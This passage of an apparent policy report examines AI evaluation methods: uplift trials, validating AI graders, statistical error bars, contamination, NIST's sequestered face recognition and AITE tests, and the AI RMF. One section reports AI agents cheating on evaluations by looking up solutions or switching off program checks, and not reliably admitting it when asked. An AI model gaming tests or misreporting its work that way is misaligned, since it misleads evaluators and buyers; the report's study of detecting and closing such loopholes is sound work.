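NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other, since each did a different task. For each application, though, the kind of test makes a large difference. The television guide did worst with ordinary users, while the meal planner did worst with fixed prompts. One possible reason is that the meal planner's script includes a request for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better" and a later complaint about missing cheese, regardless of what the application has suggested.

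Users' opinions aren't enough by themselves. The meal planner got a risk score of 2.03 from users' ratings and 3.56 from annotators who read the conversations. A user with coeliac disease may not realize that a recommended sauce contains gluten. These scores come from a small pilot, and NIST was still working on how to state their uncertainty, so they are better evidence for using several kinds of test than for any conclusion about the applications.

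Sector-specific scenarios would make AI tests more useful to buyers. *NIST AI Use Scenarios Library* (Choong and Greene, 2025) describes plans to collect realistic scenarios from government, industry, universities and civil society. NIST intends to publish the library but withhold some scenarios for its own future tests.

ARIA shows how people fare with an AI system, but not how they would have fared without it. Uplift studies, the subject of the draft guide that NIST published in November 2026, add that comparison. Researchers usually choose a task, randomly assign people to do it with or without the AI system, and compare the two groups' results. Suppose radiologists read 84 of 100 scans correctly on their own and 87 with the X-ray program, and the program by itself would get 90. The uplift is three scans. Researchers can't calculate it from the program's own score, because it depends on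 how often radiologists accept good advice and reject bad advice.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) organizes trial design around four established kinds of validity. For the hospital, these concern whether the difference could be due to chance, whether the program caused it, whether reading test scans represents the job, and whether the result would hold at other hospitals. A fifth principle covers transparency, repeatability and verification.

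Uplift studies come closest to measuring what a buyer pays for, but they are expensive, and so slow that the developer may replace the model before the results appear. Participants get better at using AI during the study, and some people in the group without AI may use a chatbot anyway, which makes the measured uplift too small. Few hospitals could afford to run one for every product, so the case for sharing these studies is stronger than for a cheap multiple-choice test.

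### Checking AI graders

Many useful tasks, such as summarizing a patient's hospital stay, have no single correct answer that software can check against. Evaluators can ask people to grade the results, but they often use another AI model. In Bean and colleagues' review, 17% of the benchmarks were graded this way at least in part. The International Network's guide advises evaluators to validate an AI grader against human judgments on a representative sample. It also warns that automation can push evaluators toward testing abilities that are easy to score by machine.

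A grader can agree with people at a high rate and still miss every bad answer. If doctors consider 90% of the summaries acceptable, a grader that passes every summary will agree with them 90% of the time. Evaluators therefore need separate counts of the good answers the grader fails and the bad ones it passes. They should do this for each model they compare, because a grader that scores one seller's long-winded style too highly could reverse the ranking while agreeing with doctors fairly well overall.

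Bean and colleagues had to do a similar check on the AI model that screened papers for their review. They compared its decisions with human labels on 50 papers, and it scored 84% on a measure that combines the share of relevant papers it found with the share of its selections that were relevant. That is decent, but it means some of the 1,667 papers the model rejected probably belonged in the review.

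Answer keys written by people need checking too. The Princeton researchers found errors in the grading of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. An agent that was confident in a correct solution looked overconfident if the key was wrong. When the researchers used only tasks with verified grading, almost every agent's ability to predict its own failures appeared to improve.

### One test, many buyers

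The more people rely on a test, the more its validity is worth. Suppose 400 hospitals are choosing between two X-ray programs, and picking the worse one costs a hospital $200,000. If each hospital runs its own small trial and 30% of them choose wrongly, their mistakes cost $24 million. A shared test with a 10% chance of favouring the worse program lowers the expected cost to $8 million. If the shared test is invalid and no better than a coin toss, the expected cost rises to $40 million.

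In the earlier example, a shared test also saved the hospitals $10 million in staff time. Including that saving, the good test is worth $26 million before its own costs, while the invalid one loses $6 million.

An invalid shared test is also harder to detect. When hospitals run separate trials, some get conflicting results and have reason to investigate. When they all use one test and it favours the worse program, all 400 buy that program, at a cost of $80 million, and none has a conflicting result. Developers then work on whatever raises scores on the test, so the next products may have the same fault. Government endorsement would make this worse by persuading more hospitals to rely on the test.

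The figures are invented, but they suggest that some of the money should go to checking whether test scores predict results in hospitals. Turning the invalid test into the good one is worth $32 million to these hospitals, more than ten times the $3 million that the test cost to build and maintain in the earlier example. A public program that spends its whole budget on writing questions and running models could easily do more harm than good.

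## Estimating a score and its uncertainty

Suppose a hospital wants an AI assistant to answer its pharmacists' questions about medicines, and one model scores 80% on a test of 198 such questions. Even if these are the right kind of questions, the model might have scored 76% or 84% on another 198. It might also score 78% if it took the same test again, because a chatbot's answers are partly random. How much this variation matters depends on what the hospital wants the score to measure.

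*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things a score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is a system's expected score on the particular questions in a benchmark, while generalized accuracy is its expected score on the wider population of questions that the benchmark samples. NIST's summary of the report, *New Report*, warns that evaluators often publish a single accuracy figure without making clear which they mean.

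The hospital needs generalized accuracy, since its pharmacists won't be asking the 198 test questions. Benchmark accuracy is the right target when the particular questions matter. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving test whose questions are public. An evaluator also needs benchmark accuracy to check its own set-up. When CAISI evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it first confirmed that it could reproduce the developer's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. A large difference would have pointed to a configuration error, because CAISI and the developer used the same questions.

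### Two sources of variation

A model's score depends on which questions the test happens to include and on how the model happens to answer them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that the two variances add up. If the test has *n* questions and the model attempts each one *K* times, the variance of the average score as an estimate of generalized accuracy is

(between-question variance)/*n* + (within-question variance)/(*nK*).

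The between-question variance measures how much the model's chance of success differs between questions. The within-question variance measures how inconsistently it answers the same question. Only the within-question variance contributes to the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy, because the set of questions is fixed.

Say that the hospital's test has a between-question variance of 0.10 and a within-question variance of 0.06. With one attempt per question, the variance for generalized accuracy is 0.16/198. Its square root, the standard error, is 2.8 percentage points, and 1.96 standard errors give a 95% margin of ±5.6 points. The other margins follow in the same way:

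| Attempts per question | Generalized accuracy | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±5.6 points | ±3.4 points |
| 10 | ±4.5 points | ±1.1 points |

Making ten attempts at each of these 198 questions gives a good estimate of the model's accuracy on them, but adds little information about its accuracy on others. Even unlimited attempts would leave a margin of ±4.4 points for generalized accuracy. If the hospital instead used its 1,980 attempts on 1,980 different questions, the margin would fall to ±1.8 points. However, an expert has to write and check each new question, while another attempt takes only computing time.

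Evaluators can make a model more consistent by turning down its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, but Miller advises against doing so just to reduce noise. Suppose a model takes a true-or-false test, and its chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. At zero temperature, it always gets right the questions it used to get right more than half the time, and always gets the others wrong. The within-question variance disappears, but the between-question variance triples, from 1/12 to 1/4.

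The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage, so a model that misunderstands one passage may get several answers wrong. When Miller allowed for this using results from Anthropic's models, the standard error was three times as large. A hospital that tests an X-ray program on several scans from each patient has the same problem.

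*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against using the usual error bars on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, where they tend to be too narrow. In an extreme case, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 100.0 ± 0.0 on 30 mathematics problems. A model that could solve only 90% of all such problems would still have about a 4% chance of solving all 30.

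Neither term covers the choice of prompt. CAISI ran its mathematics tests with a prompt supplied by the Chinese developer Z.ai, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. Most of the standard errors it reported for those tests were about one point. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40–60% too small. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* points out that a test with a narrow margin of error can still be invalid.

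### Comparing two models

A second model gets 83% on the same 198 questions, also with ten attempts at each. If its variances are the same as the first model's, the margin for the difference in benchmark accuracy is ±1.5 points, so the second model is almost certainly better at these questions, though it may not be better at others. Treating the two generalized accuracies as separate estimates gives a margin of ±6.4 points, which is consistent with anything from a 3.4-point lead for the first model to a 9.4-point lead for the second. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

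The hospital can do better by subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question. If the 198 questions happened to be unusually easy, they were probably easy for both models, and that luck cancels out. Miller's formula for the variance of the difference subtracts twice the covariance, a measure of how far the two models find the same questions hard:

(between-question variance of A + between-question variance of B − 2 × covariance)/*n* + (within-question variance of A + within-question variance of B)/(*nK*).

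If the models' chances of success have a correlation of 0.9 across questions, the covariance is 0.09. The first bracket is then only 0.02, and the 95% margins for the difference are:

| Attempts per question | Different questions for each model | Same questions, compared one by one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±7.9 points | ±5.2 points |
| 10 | ±6.4 points | ±2.5 points |

With both improvements, the three-point lead is larger than its margin. If the correlation were only 0.5, the margin would be ±4.7, which is larger than the lead.

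Wang's results suggest that high correlations are common. In a comparison of more than 100,000 pairs of models, inconsistent answers typically added more noise to the difference in scores than the choice of questions did. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two models with about 50% accuracy must typically differ by 11 points for the gap to be significant. Either comparing the models question by question or averaging many attempts reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang's data all come from tests of correctness, so the pattern may not hold when graders rate the quality of an answer.

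These margins apply after a test has been run, but an evaluator planning one also needs enough questions to have a good chance of detecting a real difference. Miller estimates that detecting a three-point difference 80% of the time requires about 969 questions, assuming a correlation of 0.5 and no inconsistency in the answers.

Published scores are often too close for the test to distinguish the models. CAISI's July 2026 assessment reported GPQA-Diamond scores of 90.4% to 95.5% for five leading models, with standard errors of 1.5 to 2.1 points. If we treat the scores as independent, the widest gap is about equal to its 95% margin of error, and the other nine gaps are smaller than theirs. A question-by-question comparison might distinguish more of the models, but scores on this benchmark have little room left to improve.

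Comparing ten pairs also makes a false winner more likely. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs with the usual 5% threshold. At least one pair appeared to differ in 19% of the simulations. In real results from six small models on 1,497 questions, five of the fifteen pairs appeared to differ, but only three still did after a correction for the number of comparisons. A buyer who picks the top model from a long leaderboard should therefore expect its lead to be partly luck.

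### Modelling the questions

AI 800-3 recommends that evaluators consider generalized linear mixed models, a statistical method that other fields use widely and AI evaluators rarely do. A mixed model uses all the answers together to estimate how able each AI system is and how difficult each question is. In its simplest form,

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty,

where *p* is the system's chance of answering the question correctly. The method is "mixed" because it treats each system's ability as a fixed quantity and each question's difficulty as a random draw, usually from a bell curve. A system with an ability of 1.4 has an 80% chance on a question of average difficulty, which is 0 on this scale. Its chance is 35% on a question of difficulty 2 and 97% on one of difficulty −2.

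Generalized accuracy is the average of *p* over all the difficulties in the population. It usually differs from the chance of success on a question of average difficulty. If half the questions had difficulty 2 and half had −2, the system's generalized accuracy would be 66%, even though it would get a question of average difficulty right 80% of the time.

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI used a closely related equation, from the theory of exams, to combine 16 benchmarks across 35 models. It estimated GPT-5.5's ability at 1260 ± 28 and DeepSeek's at 800 ± 28, on a scale where 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times DeepSeek's. Unlike equal gaps in leaderboard rank, equal gaps on this scale always mean the same ratio of odds, but only for the kinds of task in CAISI's benchmarks and only if the equation fits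 them.

Keller and colleagues tried mixed models on results from 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, they compared the mixed model with two simpler methods. For generalized accuracy, a plain average across the questions gave the widest intervals, a method that used repeated attempts gave narrower ones, and the mixed model gave the narrowest. The estimated scores were similar. For benchmark accuracy, the plain average's intervals were far too wide because they included the variation between questions. The hospital would make the same mistake if it put a margin of ±5.6 points on its benchmark accuracy instead of ±3.4.

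The difficulty estimates also help to check the test. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were harder for the 22 models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels, which ranged from hard undergraduate level to expert level, poorly predicted which questions were hard for the models. NIST suggests that different things may be hard for people and language models, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. A question that nearly every strong model gets wrong is worth rechecking in case the answer key is wrong.

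Two tasks can have the same average score but differ in how consistently models answer a repeated question and how much their success varies between questions. In BIG-Bench Hard, "Penguins in a Table" consists of word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies" asks whether an argument is logically valid. A set of the tested models averaged roughly 83% on both. Compared with the logic problems, the models were more consistent when they repeated a penguin problem, but their success varied more from one penguin problem to another.

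An evaluator should therefore spend money differently on the two tasks. Imagine two tests of 100 questions, both with 83% accuracy and a margin of ±7.3 points after one attempt at each question. In the first, 0.12 of the total variance of 0.14 is between questions, so ten attempts at each question only reduce the margin to ±6.8. In the second, only 0.04 is between questions, and ten attempts reduce the margin to ±4.4. The evaluator needs to add questions to make the first score much more precise, but can gain a lot on the second test by repeating the existing ones. A user could also get better logic answers by asking several times and taking the majority answer, provided the model is usually right on each question.

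The mixed model gets its extra precision from extra assumptions. The simple version above assumes that difficulties follow a bell curve, that answers are independent once ability and difficulty are known, and that each system has a single ability, so a question that is harder for one system is harder for all of them. CAISI's results give some reason to doubt the last assumption. CAISI rated Anthropic's Opus 4.6 well above DeepSeek V4 Pro in overall ability, 999 to 800, yet DeepSeek scored slightly higher on all three mathematics tests. The differences in mathematics are small enough to be chance, but we would also expect them if DeepSeek were relatively good at mathematics.

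Evaluators can check some of these assumptions. They can plot the estimated difficulties to see whether they resemble a bell curve, or simulate results from the fitted model and compare them with the real ones. They can also compare the fitted model's estimate with one from a simpler method, as Keller and colleagues did. For questions that come in groups, Mandujano Reyes suggests comparing the mixed model's standard error with Miller's, which doesn't assume that questions are equally related in every group. If the two disagree, a likely reason is that this assumption is wrong. Mandujano Reyes's first attempt left out the effect of individual questions, which inflated the standard error for comparing two models from 1.30 to 1.57 points.

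*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) raises a broader concern about the exam methods behind CAISI's equation. These methods are meant for many people taking a test with relatively few questions, whereas AI benchmarks usually have few models and far more questions. The models' abilities may also cluster, since many of the models come from the same few companies. Wang adds that when answers are inconsistent, evaluators can't reliably attribute the noise to individual questions. The mixed model seems most useful to an organization like NIST, which can run many AI models and hire statisticians to check the fit. A hospital comparing two assistants can get most of the benefit by comparing their results question by question.

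### When a test is worth paying for

A buyer doesn't always need a significant difference. If the hospital has to buy one of two assistants that cost the same, and it has no other reason to prefer either, it should buy the one with the higher score, even if the lead is within the margin of error. That assistant is more likely to be the better one. The margin of error matters when the hospital already has a preference or is deciding whether to pay for more testing.

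According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's national institute for AI evaluation advises evaluators with limited resources to first establish who will use the results and which results would change the next step. Economists measure how much seeing a result is expected to improve a decision, and call this the value of information. It is zero if every possible result would lead to the same decision.

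Suppose the hospital is 70% sure that assistant A is better than assistant B. The better one has a true lead of three points, and buying the worse one would cost the hospital $200,000 over the life of the contract. Without a test, the hospital buys A and has an expected loss of 30% of $200,000, or $60,000. No test can be worth more than that. If the hospital looks only at which assistant scores higher, and the variances and correlation are the same as before, the value of a test depends on its design:

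| Test | Chance that the better assistant wins | Value to the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 50 different questions for each, one attempt | 65% | $0 |
| 198 different questions for each, one attempt | 77% | $14,000 |
| The same 198 questions, one attempt | 87% | $34,000 |
| The same 198 questions, ten attempts | 99% | $58,000 |

With the last test, the hospital buys the wrong assistant only 1% of the time. Its expected loss falls from $60,000 to $2,000, so the test is worth $58,000. The better assistant usually wins the first test, but that test is worth nothing if the hospital looks only at which assistant won. If B won, the hospital would still be 56% sure that A was better and would buy A anyway. The size of the lead could give the test some value, since a very large win for B should change the hospital's mind.

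If a trial costs $25,000, the hospital should pay for either test that asks both assistants the same questions, but not for the tests that ask them different questions. Using the same questions costs almost nothing extra, and with 198 questions and a single attempt it adds $20,000 to the value of the test.

Even the best test is worth only about $8,000 to a hospital that is already 95% sure of A, too little to justify running its own trial. But if 400 such hospitals shared a $3 million test, each would pay $7,500, slightly less than the test is worth to it. A hospital that has to buy A under an existing contract gains nothing from the test, so an estimate of the test's public benefits should exclude it.

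## Keeping tests secret and neutral

Those 400 hospitals would get much less for their $3 million if the sellers had already seen the questions. NIST has addressed this problem longest in face recognition, where it runs the sellers' software itself on photographs the sellers never see. In July 2026 it began offering similar tests for other kinds of AI.

### How public tests lose their value

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can happen without dishonesty, because developers train on text from the web, where public tests end up. Suppose a model can answer 70% of fresh questions and has memorized the answers to a fifth of the test. It scores 76% (80% of 70, plus 20) and beats an uncontaminated model that scores 74%. The margin of error doesn't account for this effect.

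A developer can also inflate a score without training on any of the test's questions. If it builds 20 equally good versions of a model, and their scores on a public test vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the best of the 20 will typically score almost four points above the true level. If the developer releases that version and advertises its score, a rival that tested only one version will look worse than it should in comparison.

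Even a fairly run test becomes less useful as it saturates, which happens when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer separate them. The leading models are already near that point on GPQA-Diamond. Mistakes in the answer key also matter more when scores are high. A model that scores 95.5% on 198 questions has missed about nine, and if the key were wrong on four questions, nearly half of those misses could be due to the key.

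AI agents, which use tools such as a web browser to work through a task, can also cheat during the test. Hamin and Edelman (2025), in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched CAISI's old test logs for cases where a model exploited a gap between what a task was meant to measure and how the evaluators set it up. Some models looked up the solution, which can happen even if the test is newer than the model. Others satisfied the automatic grader without doing the task, such as by switching off a check in a program instead of fixing the fault. They found successful cheating in well under 1% of the logs from two public benchmarks, one on hacking puzzles and one on software repair. The rate was 4.8% on CAISI's own version of a third benchmark, on exploiting known software flaws.

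Those rates are lower bounds, and CAISI found that unsuccessful attempts were much more common. The highest rate came from a partly secret test, in which CAISI had added private tasks to the public ones. Secrecy doesn't help when the scoring rule has a loophole. The test had only 15 tasks, so a loophole in one could add almost seven points to a model's score.

In July 2026 CyberScoop covered a study by Britain's AI Security Institute in which five newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic all tried to cheat in hacking exercises. They didn't reliably admit it when asked. Hamin and Edelman recommend that evaluators read the transcripts with the help of AI tools, close the loopholes, and state clearly what a model may do.

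If alignment is easy, developers should be able to train models to respect such rules, and this problem will shrink. The other problems will remain, because an obedient model may still have seen the questions, its developer will still want a high score, and better models will saturate tests even faster.

### NIST's face recognition tests

In a sequestered test, a third party tests developers' software on data the developers never see. NIST has run one such test since 2000, the Face Recognition Vendor Test, now called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. Romine, then head of NIST's information technology laboratory, explained the rules to Congress in January 2020 in *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)*. Any organization in the world can enter for free. NIST provides no training data, forbids the software to adapt to the test photographs, and publishes the results under the developer's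 name. Developers submit compiled programs, so they can enter without revealing how their software works.

NIST publishes error rates but sets no pass mark, so buyers decide what is good enough. It does restrict entry to one part of the program. In October, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* that newcomers to the database-search test must first reach a minimum accuracy at comparing pairs of photographs.

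Software that compares two photographs can make two kinds of error. It makes a false match when it takes two different people for the same person, and a false non-match when it fails to recognize two photographs of one person. Patrick Grother, who ran the tests, explained the consequences to Route Fifty in *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches*. On a phone, a false non-match only makes the owner try again, while a false match lets a stranger in.

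The software gives each pair a similarity score, and whoever operates it chooses how high the score must be to count as a match. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches but more false non-matches, so a seller could make either rate look good on its own. NIST therefore fixes one rate and compares algorithms on the other. Biometric Update reported in March 2026 that, with false matches held to one in a million, an algorithm from Iris ID failed to match 1.08% of genuine pairs in a category of border photographs. At that rate, about 10,800 of every million honest travellers would need a second try or a human check.

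Searching a database is harder, because every extra person in it could be a lookalike. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018) tested 127 algorithms, mainly on 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people. To measure progress, they also repeated a 2013 test exactly, with a database of 1.6 million people. The table shows how often the most accurate algorithm of each year failed to find someone who was in the database.

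| What counted as a miss | 2013 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| The right person was not among the top 20 candidates | 2.9% | 0.15% |
| The right person was not the top candidate | 4.1% | 0.23% |
| The right person scored below a strict threshold | 9.7% | 1.6% |

NIST's finding that misses had fallen by a factor of 20 comes from the first row. The last row shows a sixfold fall when the software may wrongly name somebody in only one of every 1,000 searches for people who aren't in the database. The gap between the two ways of scoring was even wider with 12 million people. A Microsoft algorithm failed to put the right person first in 0.45% of searches, but missed 15.8% under the strict threshold. The lower figure is relevant to a detective who will look through the candidates anyway, and the higher one to a licensing office that checks thousands of applicants a day and can't review every candidate.

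Error rates on the same task also varied between algorithms, from a few tenths of a percent to more than 50%. A buyer who chose badly could lose far more than the three points that separated the hospital's two assistants. But the test covered only companies that volunteered, and IAPP, a privacy association, noted that Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM had not taken part. Romine added that the entries were prototypes, so a customer might not be able to buy the version that NIST had tested.

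In the same IAPP article, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League called NIST's benchmarks "gold standards" but criticized the 2018 test for reporting only overall accuracy. NIST was already studying demographic differences, and the study it published in December 2019 covered 189 algorithms and 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. When the software compared pairs of images, false-match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates often differed by less than a factor of three. A hundredfold difference means that a threshold that lets through one impostor in a million from one group lets through one in 10,000 from another.

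Most algorithms produced false matches more often for women than men, for the old and the young than the middle-aged, and for Asian and African American faces than white ones. Some algorithms developed in Asia showed no such dramatic gap between Asian and white faces. NIST didn't study the causes, though Romine suggested training data as one possibility. In database searches, some of the most accurate algorithms had similar false-positive rates across the groups NIST compared. A buyer could therefore reduce the problem by choosing carefully, but couldn't have done so using sellers' own overall accuracy figures.

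The demographic differences persisted in the September 2026 results for comparing pairs of images, according to Singal (2026) in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*. In database searches, the leaders are now close in accuracy, as Singal reported in August in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*. As early as 2023, one company had correctly matched 99.88% of faces in a test with 12 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*.

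Algorithms can still improve in the harder categories. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor, announced in August that its errors on visa and border photographs had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. NIST can also use a bigger database, older photographs or faces in profile to make the test harder without inventing new questions.

Sellers advertise these results, which suggests they expect buyers to care. The tests can also help lesser-known companies. In September 2026 a little-known American developer, TrueSight Laboratories, rose to near the top of the database-search rankings, as Singal reported in *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality*. Tassey warned that an innovative seller can lose its lead while buyers check its new product, and a free public test shortens that delay.

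### Whether the tests drove progress

Brian Martin, a research director at IDEMIA, told Route Fifty that face recognition would probably not have come so far without NIST's tests, because they make companies compete. Grother and colleagues also wrote that NIST's evaluations had fostered improvements. Both had an interest in that conclusion, since Martin's company does well in the tests and Grother's team runs them.

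Grother and colleagues, like Martin, attribute the gains between 2013 and 2018 to a bigger cause, deep convolutional neural networks. These networks learn what to look for in images instead of relying on features that engineers have chosen. The timing supports this explanation. Between NIST's 2010 and 2013 tests of database searches, the leading company cut its misses by only about 30% and most others by around 10%. The twentyfold improvement came during a five-year gap between tests. Much of the early research on neural networks for faces used public benchmarks of press and social media photographs, which NIST considered too easy for large-scale searches.

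The tests probably did more to spread the new methods than to create them. Grother told IAPP that companies generally don't know how their accuracy compares with their rivals', and a developer that learns it is far behind has a reason to switch. The 2018 results also gave agencies a reason to replace old software. For an agency that makes 100,000 searches a year for people in its database, cutting the miss rate from 2.9% to 0.15% means 2,750 fewer misses. Romine also attributes part of the success of mugshot searches to photography standards that NIST first developed in the late 1990s.

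A benefit-cost calculation should therefore credit the tests with better purchases and faster adoption, and attribute most of the twentyfold improvement to the new technology. Estimating how much the tests sped up adoption would take the kind of study economists have done of NIST's search-engine tests.

### The AI Technology Evaluation

NIST's new program, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), applies the sequestered approach to many subjects at once. According to NIST's road map (2026), participants can join in two ways. A data provider contributes a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it, then learns how leading models do. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data. The hospital could be a data provider, with its own X-rays as the test.

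The road map has four phases. NIST will accept a very limited number of outside tests and models in the first phase, a small but more varied set in the second, and a large number in the third. The fourth phase is continued growth. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests and to automate the process fully, but gives no dates, since the pace depends on its capacity and on how many organizations take part. NIST also promises to publish a measure of uncertainty with each score.

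AITE started with three tests and results from one open-source model, which NIST's *AITE Test Results* lists only as "Example Model 1". The tests use images, and lower scores are better.

| Task | Size of test | Model's score (95% interval) | Score for ignoring the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell whether an electrical diagram shows zero, one or two quantum dots | 641 images | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) | 0.22 or less |
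| Tell whether a list of genetic variants is correct | 10,000 images | 0.56 (0.55 to 0.57) | 0.50 |
| Spot a public safety event in three video frames | 3,000 sets | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10) | 1.00 |

The last column follows from NIST's scoring formulas. In the specification for the genome test, NIST (2026) averages the rates of two kinds of error, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.50. For quantum dots, tiny structures that trap single electrons, NIST (2026) averages the squared errors in the model's three probabilities. A model that always answers "one third each" scores at most 0.22. The example model would have done better on both tests by ignoring the pictures, which is useful to know before a laboratory relies on such a model.

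The good result on public safety is less certain than it looks. In that specification, NIST (2026) counts a false alarm as 20 times as costly as a missed event and assumes that events are present 1% of the time. The score works out as

miss rate + 1,980 × false-alarm rate.

With at most 3,000 sets of frames, a single false alarm would add at least 0.66 to the score. So if NIST applied the formula as printed, a model that scored 0.07 missed about 7% of events and raised no false alarms. But a model with a true false-alarm rate of 0.1% would have about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 sets without a false alarm, and its expected score would be about 2, which is worse than ignoring the images. The published interval doesn't account for this possibility because NIST calculates it by repeatedly resampling the observed results, and resampling results that contain no false alarms can't produce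 one.

In mid-August the results page still listed only the example model, and NIST does not appear to have published results for any others by early December. So far, AITE is a design with a small demonstration. NIST cautions in *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* that scores on these few tasks shouldn't be expected to carry over to new data.

### The limits of secrecy

NIST can keep its face tests secret because developers give it their software. Many leading AI companies don't release their models and sell access over a network instead. If NIST tests such a model in the usual way, it has to send the questions to the company's computers, where the company could keep them. NIST accepts any model that fits AITE's software interface, and it promises to protect submitted models as controlled government information, but that does not settle what happens when a company won't submit one.

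NIST could ask companies for a binding promise not to store the questions, or run the model on secure computers that neither side fully controls. It could also treat every question as public once sent. A bank of 2,000 questions would then last ten rounds of 200. NIST could give every round to a frozen open model on its own machines to see whether the questions had become harder.

Results can also leak information even when the questions stay secret. A developer that enters 20 versions of its software and sells the one that scores highest benefits from luck, just as it would on a public test. The face program has accepted entries continuously in some form since 2017. Limiting how often a developer can enter, or adding a final test on photographs held back from earlier rounds, would make its results more reliable.

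Outsiders also have trouble checking secret data. The Princeton researchers could find mistakes in the grading of τ-bench because they could inspect it. In the 2018 face test, the best algorithms failed on the easiest measure about as often as clerical errors appeared in the photographs' labels. NIST's corrections lowered Microsoft's miss rate from 0.45% to 0.27%. NIST found the errors itself, but a less careful tester might have missed them. Publishing the method helps, since anyone can find the weakness in the public safety score from its formula. NIST could also publish old test sets and let independent auditors examine the current ones in confidence.

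A neutral tester also needs neutral data. NIST has no product in the face recognition market, and its photographs come from government agencies. In AITE, participants supply the data, and a company that supplied a dataset and also entered a model could have trained the model on it. NIST would have to rule this out or publish the connection next to the score.

Replacing worn-out tests costs least when ordinary work already produces the material for new ones. The FBI, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security take photographs for their own purposes and usually know who is in them. Hospitals produce new scans every week, and later medical tests confirm many of the diagnoses. A public program could keep an X-ray test fresh by paying mainly to collect and check the scans and protect patients' privacy. For a test like DualChem, it would have to pay chemists to write new questions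 each time.

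## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) covers management questions that testing alone doesn't settle, for any organization that builds, buys or uses AI. Even with a good test of X-ray software, for example, a hospital still has to decide who should act on the results and what to do if the software starts making mistakes after the hospital has bought it. The framework contains no tests of its own.

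Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST had two years from 1 January 2021 to work with public and private partners on a voluntary framework for trustworthy AI, and had to update it periodically. NIST also had to provide methods for building and assessing trustworthy systems, case studies, and common definitions of terms such as safety, robustness, fairness and bias. It could not require anyone to use particular products.

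According to its *Executive Summary* (2023), NIST developed the framework through a public request for information, a concept paper, two drafts and three workshops. The concept paper, open for comment until January 2022, included "Tiers" that NIST left out of the final version. In NIST's cybersecurity framework, tiers describe how rigorous an organization's risk management is, so they would have been the AI framework's closest equivalent to a grade. NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, less than four weeks after the deadline.

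NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

- valid and reliable: it does its intended job and keeps doing it under the expected conditions;
- safe: it doesn't endanger life, health, property or the environment;
- secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and unexpected events, or recovers from them;
- accountable and transparent: people can get information about the system and its outputs, and somebody answers for the results;
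- explainable and interpretable: people can find out how it reached an output and what the output means;
- privacy-enhanced: it protects people's personal information and autonomy;
- fair, with harmful bias managed.

A system has to be valid and reliable before it can be trustworthy. The other characteristics can conflict. For instance, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate when data are scarce. NIST notes that analysis can show how large such a trade-off is, but not which side to favour.

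Nearly all of the framework concerns ordinary faults. It mentions catastrophic risk only in passing, as one of several reasons to stop developing or using a system, so it would be almost as useful if alignment turned out to be easy.

### An insurer's claims assistant

The main part of the framework, the Core, divides risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. These contain 19 categories and 72 more specific outcomes. Suppose a home insurer wants an assistant that reads water damage claims and recommends paying or rejecting each one. The assistant would be built on an outside supplier's language model, and an employee would make the final decision. The insurer receives 12,000 valid water damage claims a year.

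Govern covers the whole organization. The insurer adds the assistant to an inventory of its AI systems, makes a named executive responsible for it, and trains the claims staff. It also decides how customers' complaints will reach the team that runs the assistant, what to do if the supplier's model fails, and how to retire the system safely. This produces written policies and a list of who does what, but no measurements.

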